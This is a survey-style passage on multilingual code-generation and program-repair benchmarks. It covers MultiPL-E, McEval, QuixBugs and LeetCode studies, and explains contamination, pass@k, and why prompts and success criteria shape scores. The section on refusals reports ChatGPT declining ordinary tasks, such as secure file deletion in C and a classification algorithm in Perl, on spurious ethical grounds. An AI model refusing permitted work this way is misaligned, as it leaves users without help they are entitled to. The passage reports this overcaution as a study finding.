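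These experiments show that knowing the algorithm is a large part of solving the problem in any language. They don't show that Codex carried memorised answers from one language to another, because a solution in the prompt is easier to use than one that a model saw during training. A high JavaScript score is evidence against word-for-word recall of Python code, but it doesn't rule out that the model had already seen how to solve the problem.

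The MBPP results don't settle the matter either. Cassano and colleagues found that Codex scored 60.3% on the Python problems and significantly lower on every other language. By their reasoning, this should count as a sign of contamination, but it could just as well mean that Codex is better at Python. Comparing languages can't separate the two explanations. A better test would use problems that appeared after the model's training data was collected, which is the idea behind the later benchmark Multi-LCB.

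### Does a single sample inflate pass@1?

InCoder scored 15.5% on MBPP's Python problems in Cassano and colleagues' tests, while its developers had reported 19.4%. The developers had drawn one answer per problem instead of 200, which Cassano and colleagues suspect inflated the reported score. They point out that a problem scores either 0% or 100% when only one answer is drawn, but rarely scores 100% with 200 because every answer would have to pass.

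A single answer per problem gives a correct estimate of a model's pass rate on average. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, a single answer overstates its ability in nine cases out of ten, by giving 100%, and gives 0% in the tenth, so the average is still 90%. The same follows from the pass@k formula, which for k = 1 gives the share of answers that pass. If each answer passes with probability p, that share is p on average, whether there are 200 answers or one.

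Drawing more samples per problem makes the pass@1 estimate more precise. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its score would typically vary between runs by about 4 points with one answer per problem, and by about 0.3 points with 200. Cassano and colleagues found that pass@1 stabilised after about 20 samples. Using fewer samples saves money, as they estimate that their 200 samples per problem would have cost about $37,000 for Codex alone if they had paid for access.

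Noise probably doesn't explain InCoder's 3.9-point difference. With 401 problems and a score near 15%, the standard error of a one-sample estimate is at most 1.8 points. The prompts are a more likely cause, because Cassano and colleagues added a function header that InCoder's developers had not used. The sampling settings may also have differed. For example, if the developers' single answer was the greedy one, the two scores measured slightly different things.

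### Translation errors and Python habits

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *McEval* that benchmarks translated from Python lack diversity. Every language gets the same problems, with the same mistakes and the same Python way of organising data.

Some of the inherited mistakes are harmless, such as the typing errors that MultiPL-E's prompts reproduce from the originals ("is" for "if"), but others can change the problem. One HumanEval function returns a pair of numbers, either of which may be missing, and its Python test expects `(None, None)` when both are. In the R translation that Cassano and colleagues print as an example, the expected result is `c(NULL, NULL)`. R drops empty values when it builds a vector, so this is the same as a single `NULL`. An answer that returns a list of two `NULL` values translates the Python result faithfully but fails the test.

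Cassano and colleagues checked the prompts and tests of 23 problems by hand in every language. They chose problems with a wide variety of types and values, so the check is more useful than its size suggests, but it can't rule out errors in the other problems.

The effect of Python's data types seems modest. Across all the languages, the type of data in a problem made no statistically significant difference. Codex struggled with tuple problems in Java but handled them well in JavaScript, though neither language has tuples.

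A more basic limitation is that MultiPL-E tests every language with the same short exercises in processing lists and strings, even though programmers use different languages for different work. Rust, for example, is common in systems software and R in statistics. Cassano and colleagues call this mismatch the main threat to the validity of their results. A high score in R is weak evidence that a model can analyse a dataset.

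Hand translation, as in HumanEval-X, can avoid errors like the one in R. It takes more labour, which is probably why HumanEval-X covers only four new languages while MultiPL-E covers 18. It also makes the benchmark slightly less parallel, since a Java test with different rounding no longer specifies quite the same function. The choice of problems is unchanged, since they still come from HumanEval.

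### McEval: new problems in 40 languages

Chai and colleagues instead had ten software developers write new problems for McEval. The benchmark has 2,007 synthesis problems in 40 languages, about 50 for each, as well as explanation and completion tasks. The languages include Python, Java, Fortran, Haskell and Markdown. At least two people worked on each problem independently. Three volunteers then checked the benchmark, found more than 90% of it correct and fixed the errors.

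At least one McEval problem is also in HumanEval, although the paper describes its problems as "not from HumanEval or MBPP". One of the examples it prints, a Rust function that separates groups of parentheses, is the second problem in HumanEval, with the same name and almost the same docstring. This single example doesn't show how much the two benchmarks overlap.

The following scores are for one greedy answer per problem:

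| Model | Average of 40 languages | Python | JavaScript | Rust | Haskell | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.2% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 63.4% | 78.0% | 60.0% | 71.7% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 52.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| WizardCoder, 15B (2023) | 28.0% | 30.0% | 52.0% | 24.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

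The averages put the models in a believable order, but comparisons between languages are much less reliable. GPT-4o probably isn't better at Haskell than at Python, because McEval has different problems for each language and the Haskell set may be easier. The sets are also small. With 50 problems, a single one changes the score by two points, and a score of 76% has a standard error of about six points. GPT-4o scored 32% on Scala, less than half of GPT-3.5's score, which looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than a lack of skill.

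McEval therefore lacks the main advantage of a parallel benchmark, but its problems are more varied. It is better for comparing models within a language, while MultiPL-E is better for comparing one model's performance across languages.

Chai and colleagues compared the scores of open models on 11 languages that appear in both MultiPL-E and McEval. Models that did well across these languages on one benchmark generally did well on the other, so translation errors probably don't distort the ranking of models very much. The agreement was weaker on Python, where many models had noticeably different scores on the two benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the Python problems. Contamination is another possible cause, because HumanEval's Python problems have been public since 2021.

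### Newer benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved away from short, isolated exercises. *M2G-Eval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes code from GitHub repositories created or updated after January 1, 2024. A model has to fill in a missing line, block, function or class, given the surrounding file and related code from the same project. The benchmark has 1,286 tasks in 18 languages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced the candidate tasks, and ten graduate and doctoral students reviewed and corrected them.

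This brings the problems closer to real programming and reduces contamination, although a repository updated in 2024 may still contain older code. The drawback is that M2G-Eval returns to similarity scoring. It counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the reference answer, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from one.

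The previous section's method for finding the larger of two numbers shows the problem with this. The unchanged bug differs from the reference in one of nine tokens, so it scores 0.89. The correct rewrite with `Math.max` has ten tokens and needs six changes to match the reference, so it scores 0.40.

In the seven languages that lack at least one of the four task sizes, including C++, Go and Rust, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 42.3 out of 100 for single lines, 36.6 for blocks and 27.6 for functions. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer code is harder for models. That is plausible, but longer code can also be written correctly in more ways, which would lower its similarity to the reference even if it worked. Without tests, it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributes.

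HumanEval-X++ combines two benchmarks from 2022, HumanEval-X and MultiPL-E. In *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*, Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with solutions in Rust and the five HumanEval-X languages and ask a model to translate them into 25 languages. They give the model no docstrings. The headers and tests in the target languages come from MultiPL-E's compilers, which now also cover languages such as Haskell, OCaml and Ada.

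The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, before and after giving it extra training in translation. The training rewarded translations that a second model judged likely to pass the tests. These are pass@1 scores with the model's reasoning mode switched off:

| Target languages, by use on GitHub | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine most used | 75.2% | 85.6% |
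| Next seven | 51.7% | 72.2% |
| Nine least used | 31.8% | 43.3% |
| All 25 | 52.4% | 66.0% |

Small models have improved considerably since 2022. When translating from Python to JavaScript, Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.8% before the extra training, while the larger CodeGen scored 43.4% on the original HumanEval-X. The comparison is approximate because the tests and sampling methods differ. These results also don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do, since those are much more capable than a nine-billion-parameter model.

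The gap between popular and rare languages remains, but part of it comes from code that never runs. Before the extra training, 62.7% of the translations from C++ to Julia failed to compile. One of them lacked the function's body and its closing `end`. Afterwards, only 22.2% failed to compile. The share of correct translations rose from 36.7% to 77.8% for Julia, from 9.2% to 67.8% for Perl and from 29.9% to 86.8% for Ruby. Such large gains after brief training suggest that the model had already learned much of these languages but didn't produce answers in the form the tests required.

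Other languages hardly improved. Ada rose from 14.1% to 15.8% and OCaml from 32.0% to 35.1%, while Racket, Codex's weak point in 2022, fell from 29.5% to 27.0%. Yuki and colleagues suggest that the model may not know these languages well enough, or may still not follow the required format.

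## QuixBugs: Codex and ChatGPT repair forty small programs

QuixBugs contains 40 buggy programs, each with tests and available in both Python and Java. CodeXGLUE has more than 12,000 repair problems but no way to run the answers. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers used QuixBugs to test successive OpenAI models, whose reported scores on the Python programs rose from about 20 bugs fixed to all 40. The models improved, but the studies also used different prompts and definitions of a fix, and allowed different numbers of attempts.

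### The programs and their bugs

The programs come from a contest that Quixey, a start-up with a search engine for mobile apps, ran from 2011 to 2013. Contestants had one minute to fix a program with a bug on a single line. *QuixBugs* (Lin, Koppel and colleagues, 2017) provides 40 of these programs in Python and Java so that researchers can compare repair tools across languages.

Each program implements a well-known algorithm for a task such as sorting a list, finding the shortest path through a network or solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The Java versions are 9 to 67 lines long. The bugs fall into 14 classes, including wrong comparison operators, swapped variables and missing lines. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (Xia, Wei and Zhang, 2022) reports that all 40 Python bugs can be fixed by changing one line, but that four of the Java bugs need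 changes to more than one.

The Python version of quicksort is typical. Here it is with different variable names and a slightly different layout:

```python
def quicksort(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return []
    pivot, rest = numbers[0], numbers[1:]
    smaller = [n for n in rest if n < pivot]
    larger = [n for n in rest if n > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
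```

The function takes the first number as a pivot, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and joins the results. A second number equal to the pivot belongs to neither group, so the function drops it and [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes the bug. Most lists contain no such duplicates, and only one of the 13 Java tests for quicksort catches the bug.

### Plausible and correct patches

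Older repair tools use the tests to guide their search. Some make many small edits to a program until all its tests pass, and others work out from the tests what a faulty condition should have been. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, ran five such systems on the Java programs. They had to fix the benchmark first, because five programs didn't compile, three had wrong values in their tests, and nine printed their results without checking them.

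The systems found 64 plausible patches, meaning patches that passed all the tests, for 15 of the 40 programs. A correct patch must also work on inputs that the tests don't cover, which in practice means that it behaves like the reference answer. Ye and colleagues checked the patches with hundreds of automatically generated tests and then by hand. They rejected 33, and the remaining 31 repaired only seven programs.

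One of the rejected patches was for `find_in_sorted`, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. When the number is in the upper half, the faulty program starts its next search at the midpoint instead of one place later, so it can search the same stretch forever. A tool called Nopol left that line unchanged and added a check to an earlier condition for whether the midpoint's position was 2 or lower. The patched program passed the original tests but failed 142 of 316 new ones.

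A patch can also be correct without matching the reference. In the Java quicksort, the reference changes `else if (x > pivot)` to `else if (x >= pivot)`, while the tool Arja uses a plain `else`. The two behave identically because the preceding condition already handles numbers smaller than the pivot.

In the study's later journal version, ten tools found plausible patches for 16 programs. Studies of language models often use these results as a baseline, giving the number of programs the older tools could repair as either 16 or 7.

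### Codex: one attempt per bug

In *Automatic Program Repair with OpenAI's Codex*, Prenner and Robbes (2021) tested Codex, which had no special training in repair. They took one answer per program at temperature 0 and checked the answers by hand. Given only the faulty code, Codex fixed 21 of the 40 Python programs. Adding a docstring raised this to 23, while a hint about the bug's location lowered it to 19. Codex fixed 14 of the Java programs.

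When Codex received only the docstring, it still produced 18 correct Python programs. Adding the faulty code yielded only five more. The programs are standard algorithms, so a model can often succeed by writing the algorithm from scratch, without finding the bug. Codex also broke six of the 40 programs when Prenner and Robbes gave it the correct versions.

A two-program drop is too small to show that location hints are harmful, but a study of smaller open models found a similar effect. In *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested ten models with 60 million to 6 billion parameters on QuixBugs and three other sets of Java bugs. They marked where the faulty lines had been and asked each model to fill the gap, sometimes with the faulty lines included as a comment. A fix counted if it passed the developers' tests.

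Across the four benchmarks, the best model fixed 72% more bugs than the best earlier tool based on deep learning. The models did worse when their input included the faulty lines. Further training on pairs of faulty and fixed code improved all of them, by 31% to 1,267%, although some then relied too heavily on the faulty lines. Jiang and colleagues gave their models the location of the bug, whereas Codex usually had to find the bug as well as fix it, so the two sets of results measure different skills.

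### ChatGPT: four attempts per bug

The best-known result on QuixBugs appeared in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT "Does this program have a bug? How to fix it?" and pasted in the Python code. They removed all comments, because some contained the solution, and provided no tests or description. They made four separate requests for each program.

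Sobania and colleagues judged the answers by hand. They accepted either corrected code or an exact description of the necessary change, as long as it addressed the original bug. They didn't count complete rewrites, even ones that worked, because they assumed that ChatGPT was then reproducing an algorithm it had learned. They also rejected answers that fixed the bug but introduced a new one.

By these rules, ChatGPT fixed 19 programs. The researchers compared this with 21 for Codex, 19 for CoCoNut (a 2020 system that learned to translate faulty code into fixed code) and 7 for the standard tools. They concluded that ChatGPT was about as good as Codex and CoCoNut and much better than the standard tools.

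However, ChatGPT got credit for a program if any of its four answers was correct. The published table shows how often it succeeded:

| Correct answers out of four | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 0 | 21 |

That makes 32 correct answers out of 160, or 20%. Applying the pass@k formula to these counts gives an average of 8 programs fixed with one attempt, 12.7 with two, 16.3 with three and 19 with four. The total was still rising at the fourth attempt, so ChatGPT might have fixed more programs with more attempts.

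Codex fixed its 21 programs with a single attempt each, and CoCoNut got credit only when its top-ranked patch was correct. ChatGPT's comparable score is 8, well below both. The prompt contributed to this low score, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT was the weaker model. ChatGPT most often replied by asking for more information, and next most often by claiming that the program had no bug. Codex couldn't reply in either way because Prenner and Robbes had it write out a complete function.

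The comparison with the standard tools has different problems. Those tools worked on the Java programs and had the tests, while ChatGPT worked in Python without them. The result also depends heavily on whether the tools' score is taken as 7 or 16. Sobania and colleagues used 7 because a patch that works only on the test inputs is useless in practice. That choice is reasonable, since they held ChatGPT to an even stricter standard.

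### What one hint added

For the 21 programs that ChatGPT hadn't fixed, Sobania and colleagues started a new conversation. If the first answer was wrong again, they gave ChatGPT an input on which the function failed, with either the expected output or the error message.

One of these programs was `gcd`, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
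        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when a is divided by b. The last line should be `return gcd(b, a % b)`, so that the numbers swap places and shrink until one reaches zero. With 4 and 5, the remainder is 4, so the faulty function calls itself with 4 and 5 again and never stops.

ChatGPT first replied that the algorithm appeared to be correct and asked for more information. The researchers told it that the inputs 4 and 5 caused a recursion error. ChatGPT then traced the call, explained why it repeated forever and offered this version:

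```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if a == 0:
        return b
    else:
        return gcd(b % a, a)
```

It works, and Sobania and colleagues counted it as a fix, although it changes three lines where one would do. A repair can be hard to distinguish from a rewrite, and the researchers judged differently in a conversation about `bitcount`, which counts the ones in a number's binary form and needs `^` changed to `&`. ChatGPT offered four new functions, two of which worked, but the researchers noted that neither addressed the original bug. They acknowledged that a programmer would still find such answers useful.

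The second round raised ChatGPT's total from 19 fixed programs to 31. ChatGPT fixed three of the 21 remaining programs (14%) on its first answer in a new conversation, before receiving any hint. A hint then led to fixes for nine of the other 18 (50%).

### Feedback from failing tests

In the same month, Xia and Zhang (2023) automated this kind of hint in *Conversational Automated Program Repair*. Their method tells the model that the code is buggy and asks for a fixed version. If the patch fails the tests, the method adds the patch and one failing test to the conversation and asks again. After three unsuccessful attempts, it starts a new conversation.

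They illustrate the process with `sieve`, which lists the prime numbers up to a given limit but uses Python's `any` where it needs `all`. The model's first patch returned 4 as a prime. Given that result, the model switched to `all` but also made the loop stop one number too early. The next failing test exposed this mistake, and the third patch was correct.

Xia and Zhang left out ten of the 40 bugs because their test inputs, such as networks, were hard to express in a prompt. This left 60 of the 80 programs, 30 in each language. They counted plausible patches and, separately, correct ones, meaning patches equivalent to the developer's. The two counts rarely differed by more than one or two, so incorrect patches passed the QuixBugs tests far less often with language models than with the older tools.

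For Codex and several sizes of the open model CodeGen, they drew 50 answers per bug. These are the numbers of Python programs, out of 30, with a plausible patch:

| Model | Same prompt every time | Told only that the patch was wrong | Shown a failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350M | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| CodeGen, 2B | 23 | 20 | 26 |
| CodeGen, 6B | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| CodeGen, 16B | 29 | 27 | 30 |
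| Codex | 30 | 29 | 30 |

Telling the model only that its patch was wrong never worked better than starting over, and usually worked slightly worse. The benefit therefore came from the test, which shows what the program should do. The number of plausible patches peaked at three or four attempts per conversation and then fell, especially for the smaller models.

Xia and Zhang had to enter ChatGPT's prompts by hand, so they allowed it only one conversation of up to three attempts. ChatGPT correctly fixed 28 of the 30 Python programs and 26 of the 30 Java programs, compared with 24 and 21 for Codex under the same conditions. Some of the gain over the three attempts would probably have occurred without feedback, as happened over Sobania and colleagues' four separate requests.

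### Why ChatGPT scored 20% in one study and 80% in another

ChatGPT fixed 24 of Xia and Zhang's 30 Python programs (80%) on its first attempt, but only 20% of its answers were correct in Sobania and colleagues' earlier study. Xia and Zhang left out ten of the forty programs, but that can't explain the gap. Even if all 32 of ChatGPT's correct answers in the earlier study had been on the 30 programs that Xia and Zhang kept, its success rate on those programs would have been only 27%.

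Codex's results agree much more closely between the two tests. On the first attempt, it fixed 53% of the Python programs and 37% of the Java programs in Xia and Zhang's test, compared with 53% and 35% in Prenner and Robbes's. The smaller set of programs therefore doesn't seem to have been much easier.

ChatGPT's scores probably differ mainly because the questions were worded differently. Xia and Zhang said that the code was buggy, while Sobania and colleagues asked whether it was, which allowed ChatGPT to say no or ask for details. Xia and Zhang also accepted any patch equivalent to the reference, including rewrites, but ChatGPT rewrote programs much less often than it asked for information. Sobania and colleagues had tried other questions beforehand and saw no significant effect, so part of the gap remains unexplained. OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT during these weeks.

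A later study, *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), asked for fixes without giving tests or feedback and counted any answer that passed the tests. GPT-3.5 fixed 24 of the 40 Python programs but only 14 of the 40 Java programs. Although both studies asked directly for a fix, ChatGPT fixed 24 of 30 Java programs on its first attempt in Xia and Zhang's study. A single reported score for ChatGPT on QuixBugs is therefore a poor guide to its ability, particularly in Java.

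### Had the models already seen the answers?

The QuixBugs repository on GitHub contains both the faulty Python programs and their corrected versions, and correct versions of the same algorithms are widely available online. Prenner and Robbes warned in 2021 that Codex's training data might include the solutions.

Jiang and colleagues argue that contamination matters less for repair than for other tasks, because a model's training data usually contains either the faulty code or the fixed code, but not both. This argument is weak for QuixBugs, because its repository contains both. A model also doesn't need the pair if it can recognise the algorithm and write the correct version from memory.

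"Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair" reports that the entire repository of Defects4J, a widely used set of bugs from real Java projects, appears in one of the main sources of training data for code models. The paper therefore introduced HumanEval-Java, made by translating HumanEval's 164 problems into Java by hand and inserting new bugs. The models had certainly not seen these bugs in training, although the Python solutions had been public since 2021.

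Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Large Language Model on Software Engineering*, used problems newer than ChatGPT's training data, which ended in September 2021. They collected 151 faulty Java programs submitted to two AtCoder programming contests in 2023. In every case, the same person later submitted a working version that differed by fewer than six tokens. A fix had to pass all of the contest's tests, which averaged 38 per problem.

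The researchers gave ChatGPT the code with a request to fix it, and repeated the request until three rounds in a row brought no new fixes. ChatGPT fixed 51 programs in the first round (34%), 75 within three rounds and 109 after 35 rounds (72%). The abstract gives only the last figure. CodeT5, which they trained on the FixEval data, fixed 79 with 50 patches per bug, close to ChatGPT's total after three rounds.

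Extra information helped again. Of the 42 programs that ChatGPT hadn't fixed, it repaired 25 when given details of the error, 18 when given a description of the problem and 10 when given the bug's location. Together, the three prompts raised the total repaired to 143. Some of these gains may come from additional attempts, since the researchers repeated each new prompt many times.

These results show that ChatGPT could repair code it had never seen, but not how much contamination raised its QuixBugs scores, because the programs and bugs differ from those in QuixBugs. The first-round rate of 34% is close to the 35% that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on QuixBugs in Java, but far below the 80% that Xia and Zhang found.

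The contest problems also show how much easier it is to repair nearly correct code than to write it. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to solve the 16 problems in the two contests itself, with ten attempts at each, and it solved only three. They then gave it up to 30 rounds of feedback to debug its best attempt at each of the other 13, and it repaired two. They suggest that its own programs were much further from a working solution than the human ones. QuixBugs contains only nearly correct programs, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can debug its own code.

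### GPT-4, o1 and the end of the scale

In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 fixed 33 of the 40 Python programs and 34 of the 40 Java programs, without the gap between languages that they had found for GPT-3.5. Some of its answers changed much more than the bug. For `levenshtein`, which counts the edits needed to turn one word into another, GPT-4 replaced the recursive program with a different algorithm, which Sobania and colleagues would not have counted as a fix.

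*Can GPT-O1 Kill All Bugs?* (Hu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The study reused Sobania and colleagues' question but accepted any answer that passed the tests. On the first attempt, o1-preview fixed 38 of the 40 Python programs, the smaller o1-mini 37 and GPT-4o 35. Given the error messages from their failed patches, both o1 models raised their totals to 40 and GPT-4o reached 38.

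The main Python results show how much the rules changed over these three years:

| Study and model | What the model saw | Answers per bug | What counted as a fix | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenner and Robbes, Codex | Faulty code | 1 | Judged correct by hand | 21 of 40 |
| Sobania and colleagues, ChatGPT | Faulty code, with a question about whether it had a bug | 4 | Judged correct by hand, no rewrites | 19 of 40 |
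| Xia and Zhang, ChatGPT | Faulty code, then failing tests | Up to 3 | Equivalent to the developer's fix | 28 of 30 |
| Hu and colleagues, o1-preview | Faulty code, with a question about whether it had a bug | 1 | Passed the tests | 38 of 40 |

Hu and colleagues compare o1-preview's 38 fixes with ChatGPT's 19. Giving o1-preview one attempt instead of four makes the improvement look smaller than it was, while including rewrites in its score makes the improvement look larger. Rewrites alone can't explain the improvement, because even half of o1-preview's fixes would be more than double ChatGPT's single-attempt average of 8.

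The small differences between the newer models mean much less. O1-preview led GPT-4o by three programs on the first attempt, and by 2024 QuixBugs had been public for seven years. A perfect score also leaves no room for improvement, so QuixBugs can't distinguish between today's strongest models.

QuixBugs remains useful for weaker models. *How Small is Enough?* (2025) uses it to test small models compressed to run on modest hardware. HumanEval-Java has a similar role. A talk at ECOOP (2025), a programming conference, presented a comparison of 20 models on it, the largest with 16 billion parameters.

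Researchers are also still studying which kinds of feedback help. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeats an earlier comparison of four kinds: test results, warnings from code-checking tools, human comments and simple requests to try again. It uses problems from the HumanEval and CoderEval benchmarks and adds 100 faulty Java programs. Its Java results suggest that the quality of the feedback and the tools that produce it can affect how well a model appears to repair code.

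## ChatGPT tested language by language on everyday tasks and LeetCode problems

Two studies from August 2023 compared the code that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote in different programming languages. C++ came last by a wide margin in one study but was only about five points behind Python in the other. The studies used different tasks and, most importantly, different definitions of success.

### Forty tasks in ten languages

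*A Comparative Study of Code Generation using ChatGPT 3.5* (Buscemi, 2023) used 40 short tasks, ten each from simple algorithms, games, data science and security. They included reversing the digits of a number, writing the game Snake and rating the strength of passwords. ChatGPT attempted each task ten times in each of C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Julia, Perl, Python, R, Ruby and Smalltalk, at the default temperature of 1. The 4,000 runs cost about $6.

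The prompt asked for code "without importing libraries", followed by one test. It described each task in a single phrase, because Buscemi wanted to see how ChatGPT would interpret it. Every run ended in one of six outcomes:

- ChatGPT refused on ethical grounds.
- ChatGPT refused for another reason, usually that the task was beyond it.
- The code didn't compile (possible only in C, C++ and Go).
- The code failed while running.
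- The result was undetermined, because the program ran for more than 30 seconds or waited for a person to type something.
- The code ran successfully.

Only the last outcome counted as a success, and 1,833 runs (45.8%) reached it. The success rate was 81.5% for Julia and 7.3% for C++. JavaScript, Python and Ruby averaged 62.8%, and the less popular high-level languages other than Julia averaged 45.8%. These figures imply an average of about 22% for C and Go.

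Buscemi concludes that ChatGPT does better in high-level languages and in those with more training data. The evidence on training data is weak, because it relies on ChatGPT's own output about which languages were most common in its training data. Julia, the language in which ChatGPT succeeded most often, is also much less common than Python.

The ban on libraries may explain part of the result for C++. A C++ program normally needs a standard library header even to print a line, while Python and Julia have printing built in. If ChatGPT followed the instruction literally, its C++ code often wouldn't have compiled.

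### Refusals and unfinished games

ChatGPT's refusals depended on the programming language. It refused a security task, attacking a server by trying many usernames and passwords, all ten times in JavaScript but only once in Go. It also refused four of ten requests for a network traffic monitor in Go and wrote one for the other six.

Some refusals made little sense. ChatGPT declined to provide C code for securely deleting files, calling it unethical. It cited "ethical and practical considerations" when it declined to write a standard classification algorithm in Perl without libraries. In Smalltalk, it declined to write a complete Pac-Man because the program would be too long for one reply. Each refusal lowered the success rate for that language, but didn't show that ChatGPT would have written faulty code.

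Games had the lowest success rate in every language, partly because working games often wait for a player's input, and the study classed any program that does so as undetermined. When asked for a simple Pong in Python, ChatGPT always wrote a game for two people typing at the command line, so these programs could not count as successes. All six of the R versions that ran successfully had a computer opponent instead.

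### LeetCode's verdict on five languages

In a stricter test, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023, *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*) asked ChatGPT to solve each of 728 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, in C, C++, Java, Python and JavaScript. The prompt contained the problem description, examples and the function header. They generated one answer per problem and language at temperature 0.7 and submitted it to LeetCode, which accepts a program only if it passes all the hidden tests within a time limit.

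| Language | Accepted | Wrong answer | Didn't compile | Crashed | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 31.3% | 34.6% | 21.9% | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| C++ | 44.8% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Java | 48.7% | 37.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Python | 50.0% | 38.1% | – | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| JavaScript | 48.8% | 41.6% | – | 5.6% | 3.9% |

The scores for Java, Python and JavaScript are too close to rank. They differ by at most 1.3 points, and with 728 problems, each has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

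ChatGPT scored lower in C because more programs failed to compile or crashed, not because more gave wrong answers. About 31% of the C programs failed this way, compared with 6% of the Python programs. C leaves memory management to the programmer, and in one typical failure ChatGPT reserved too little memory for an array.

Many of the compilation failures had little to do with the language, however. Across C, C++ and Java, about half occurred because ChatGPT left the function empty. In 29 other cases, it added a `main` function, which clashed with the one LeetCode uses to run its tests.

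### Code that runs and code that works

One of Buscemi's tasks was to count the numbers from 1 to a given number that don't contain the digit 5. Here is an invented answer:

```python
def count_without_five(n):
    count = 0
    for number in range(1, n):
        if "5" not in str(number):
            count += 1
    return count

print(count_without_five(20))
```

Python's `range` stops just before its upper limit, so the loop never reaches 20. The program prints 17, but the correct answer is 18, since only 5 and 15 should be left out. Buscemi's criterion would count this as a success because the program runs. LeetCode would reject it if at least one test exposed the mistake. A test with n = 25 wouldn't expose it, because 25 contains a 5 and should be left out anyway.

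Suppose that ChatGPT gets the loop right in C++ but forgets a semicolon. The program doesn't compile, so it neither runs nor passes the tests, although it is arguably closer to a correct solution than the Python program. Python scores one and C++ zero if success means running, but both score zero if it means passing the tests.

Ranking languages by how often the generated code executes favours languages that let faulty programs run. Buscemi says the study's main limitation is that it did not check whether the code was correct. He did prompt ChatGPT to write a test, but a test written by the same model can easily contain the same mistake as the program.

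The LeetCode results allow both criteria to be applied to the same answers. Adding the accepted programs to those with wrong answers gives roughly the share that ran to the end:

| Language | Ran to the end | Accepted | Accepted, as a share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| C++ | 79% | 45% | 57% |
| Java | 86% | 49% | 56% |
| Python | 88% | 50% | 57% |
| JavaScript | 90% | 49% | 54% |

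These figures are approximate because LeetCode stops at the first failed test, and some of the wrong programs might have crashed on a later test. Python is nine points ahead of C++ in the first column, but C++ programs that ran were as likely to be correct as Python programs that ran.

Even the share of C++ programs that ran differed widely between the two studies, at 79% in the LeetCode test and 7.3% in Buscemi's. LeetCode asks for a single function and provides its header, whereas Buscemi asked for a whole program without libraries. The setting clearly mattered much more than how difficult the language was for ChatGPT.

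Diehl, Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Code*, separately scored whether ChatGPT's code compiled, ran and gave correct results in nine languages. In one task, they asked ChatGPT to compute the area between −π and 2π/3 for sin(x). GPT-4's programs in Julia, Go, Rust and Fortran compiled and ran but returned 3.5 instead of the expected −0.5.

GPT-4 had taken absolute values, so it counted the part of the curve below the axis as positive. This gives the correct total area. The expected answer, −0.5, is the integral, which counts that part as negative. The correctness score therefore depended on an ambiguous word in the prompt. LeetCode's detailed descriptions and worked examples make such misunderstandings less likely.

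### Asking ChatGPT to fix its own answers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could repair its failed programs. They gave it the problem, the program and LeetCode's error message, which for a wrong answer included the failing input and the expected output. If the new version also failed, they sent its error message, for up to five rounds. They left out empty functions and used only a sample of the wrong answers because there were so many.

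| Original failure | Programs | Accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 157 | 25 (16%) |
| Didn't compile | 155 | 40 (26%) |
| Crashed | 184 | 52 (28%) |
| Too slow | 140 | 44 (31%) |

ChatGPT was much better at removing an error than at producing a correct program. Of the 155 programs that hadn't compiled, it got 115 to run without crashing, but most of those then gave wrong answers or were too slow. Wrong answers were the hardest to repair and made up about two-thirds of the original failures, so the overall repair rate would have been closer to 16% than to 31%.

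ChatGPT repaired 16 of 35 wrong answers on easy problems, 7 of 89 on medium ones and 2 of 33 on hard ones. It needed only one round for 21 of these 25 repairs. When the researchers allowed ten rounds for ten of the remaining programs, it repaired two more.

These rates are far below ChatGPT's best results on QuixBugs, where most bugs need only a one-line fix. Of the 157 wrong answers here, 62 used an unsuitable algorithm and another 51 needed more than five lines of changes in several places.

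As on QuixBugs, some of the repairs may have succeeded more because of the extra attempts than because of the feedback. Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to solve each of 18 problems ten times, and the results often varied. On one problem in JavaScript, LeetCode accepted five of the ten answers.

### Why newer problems were so much harder for ChatGPT

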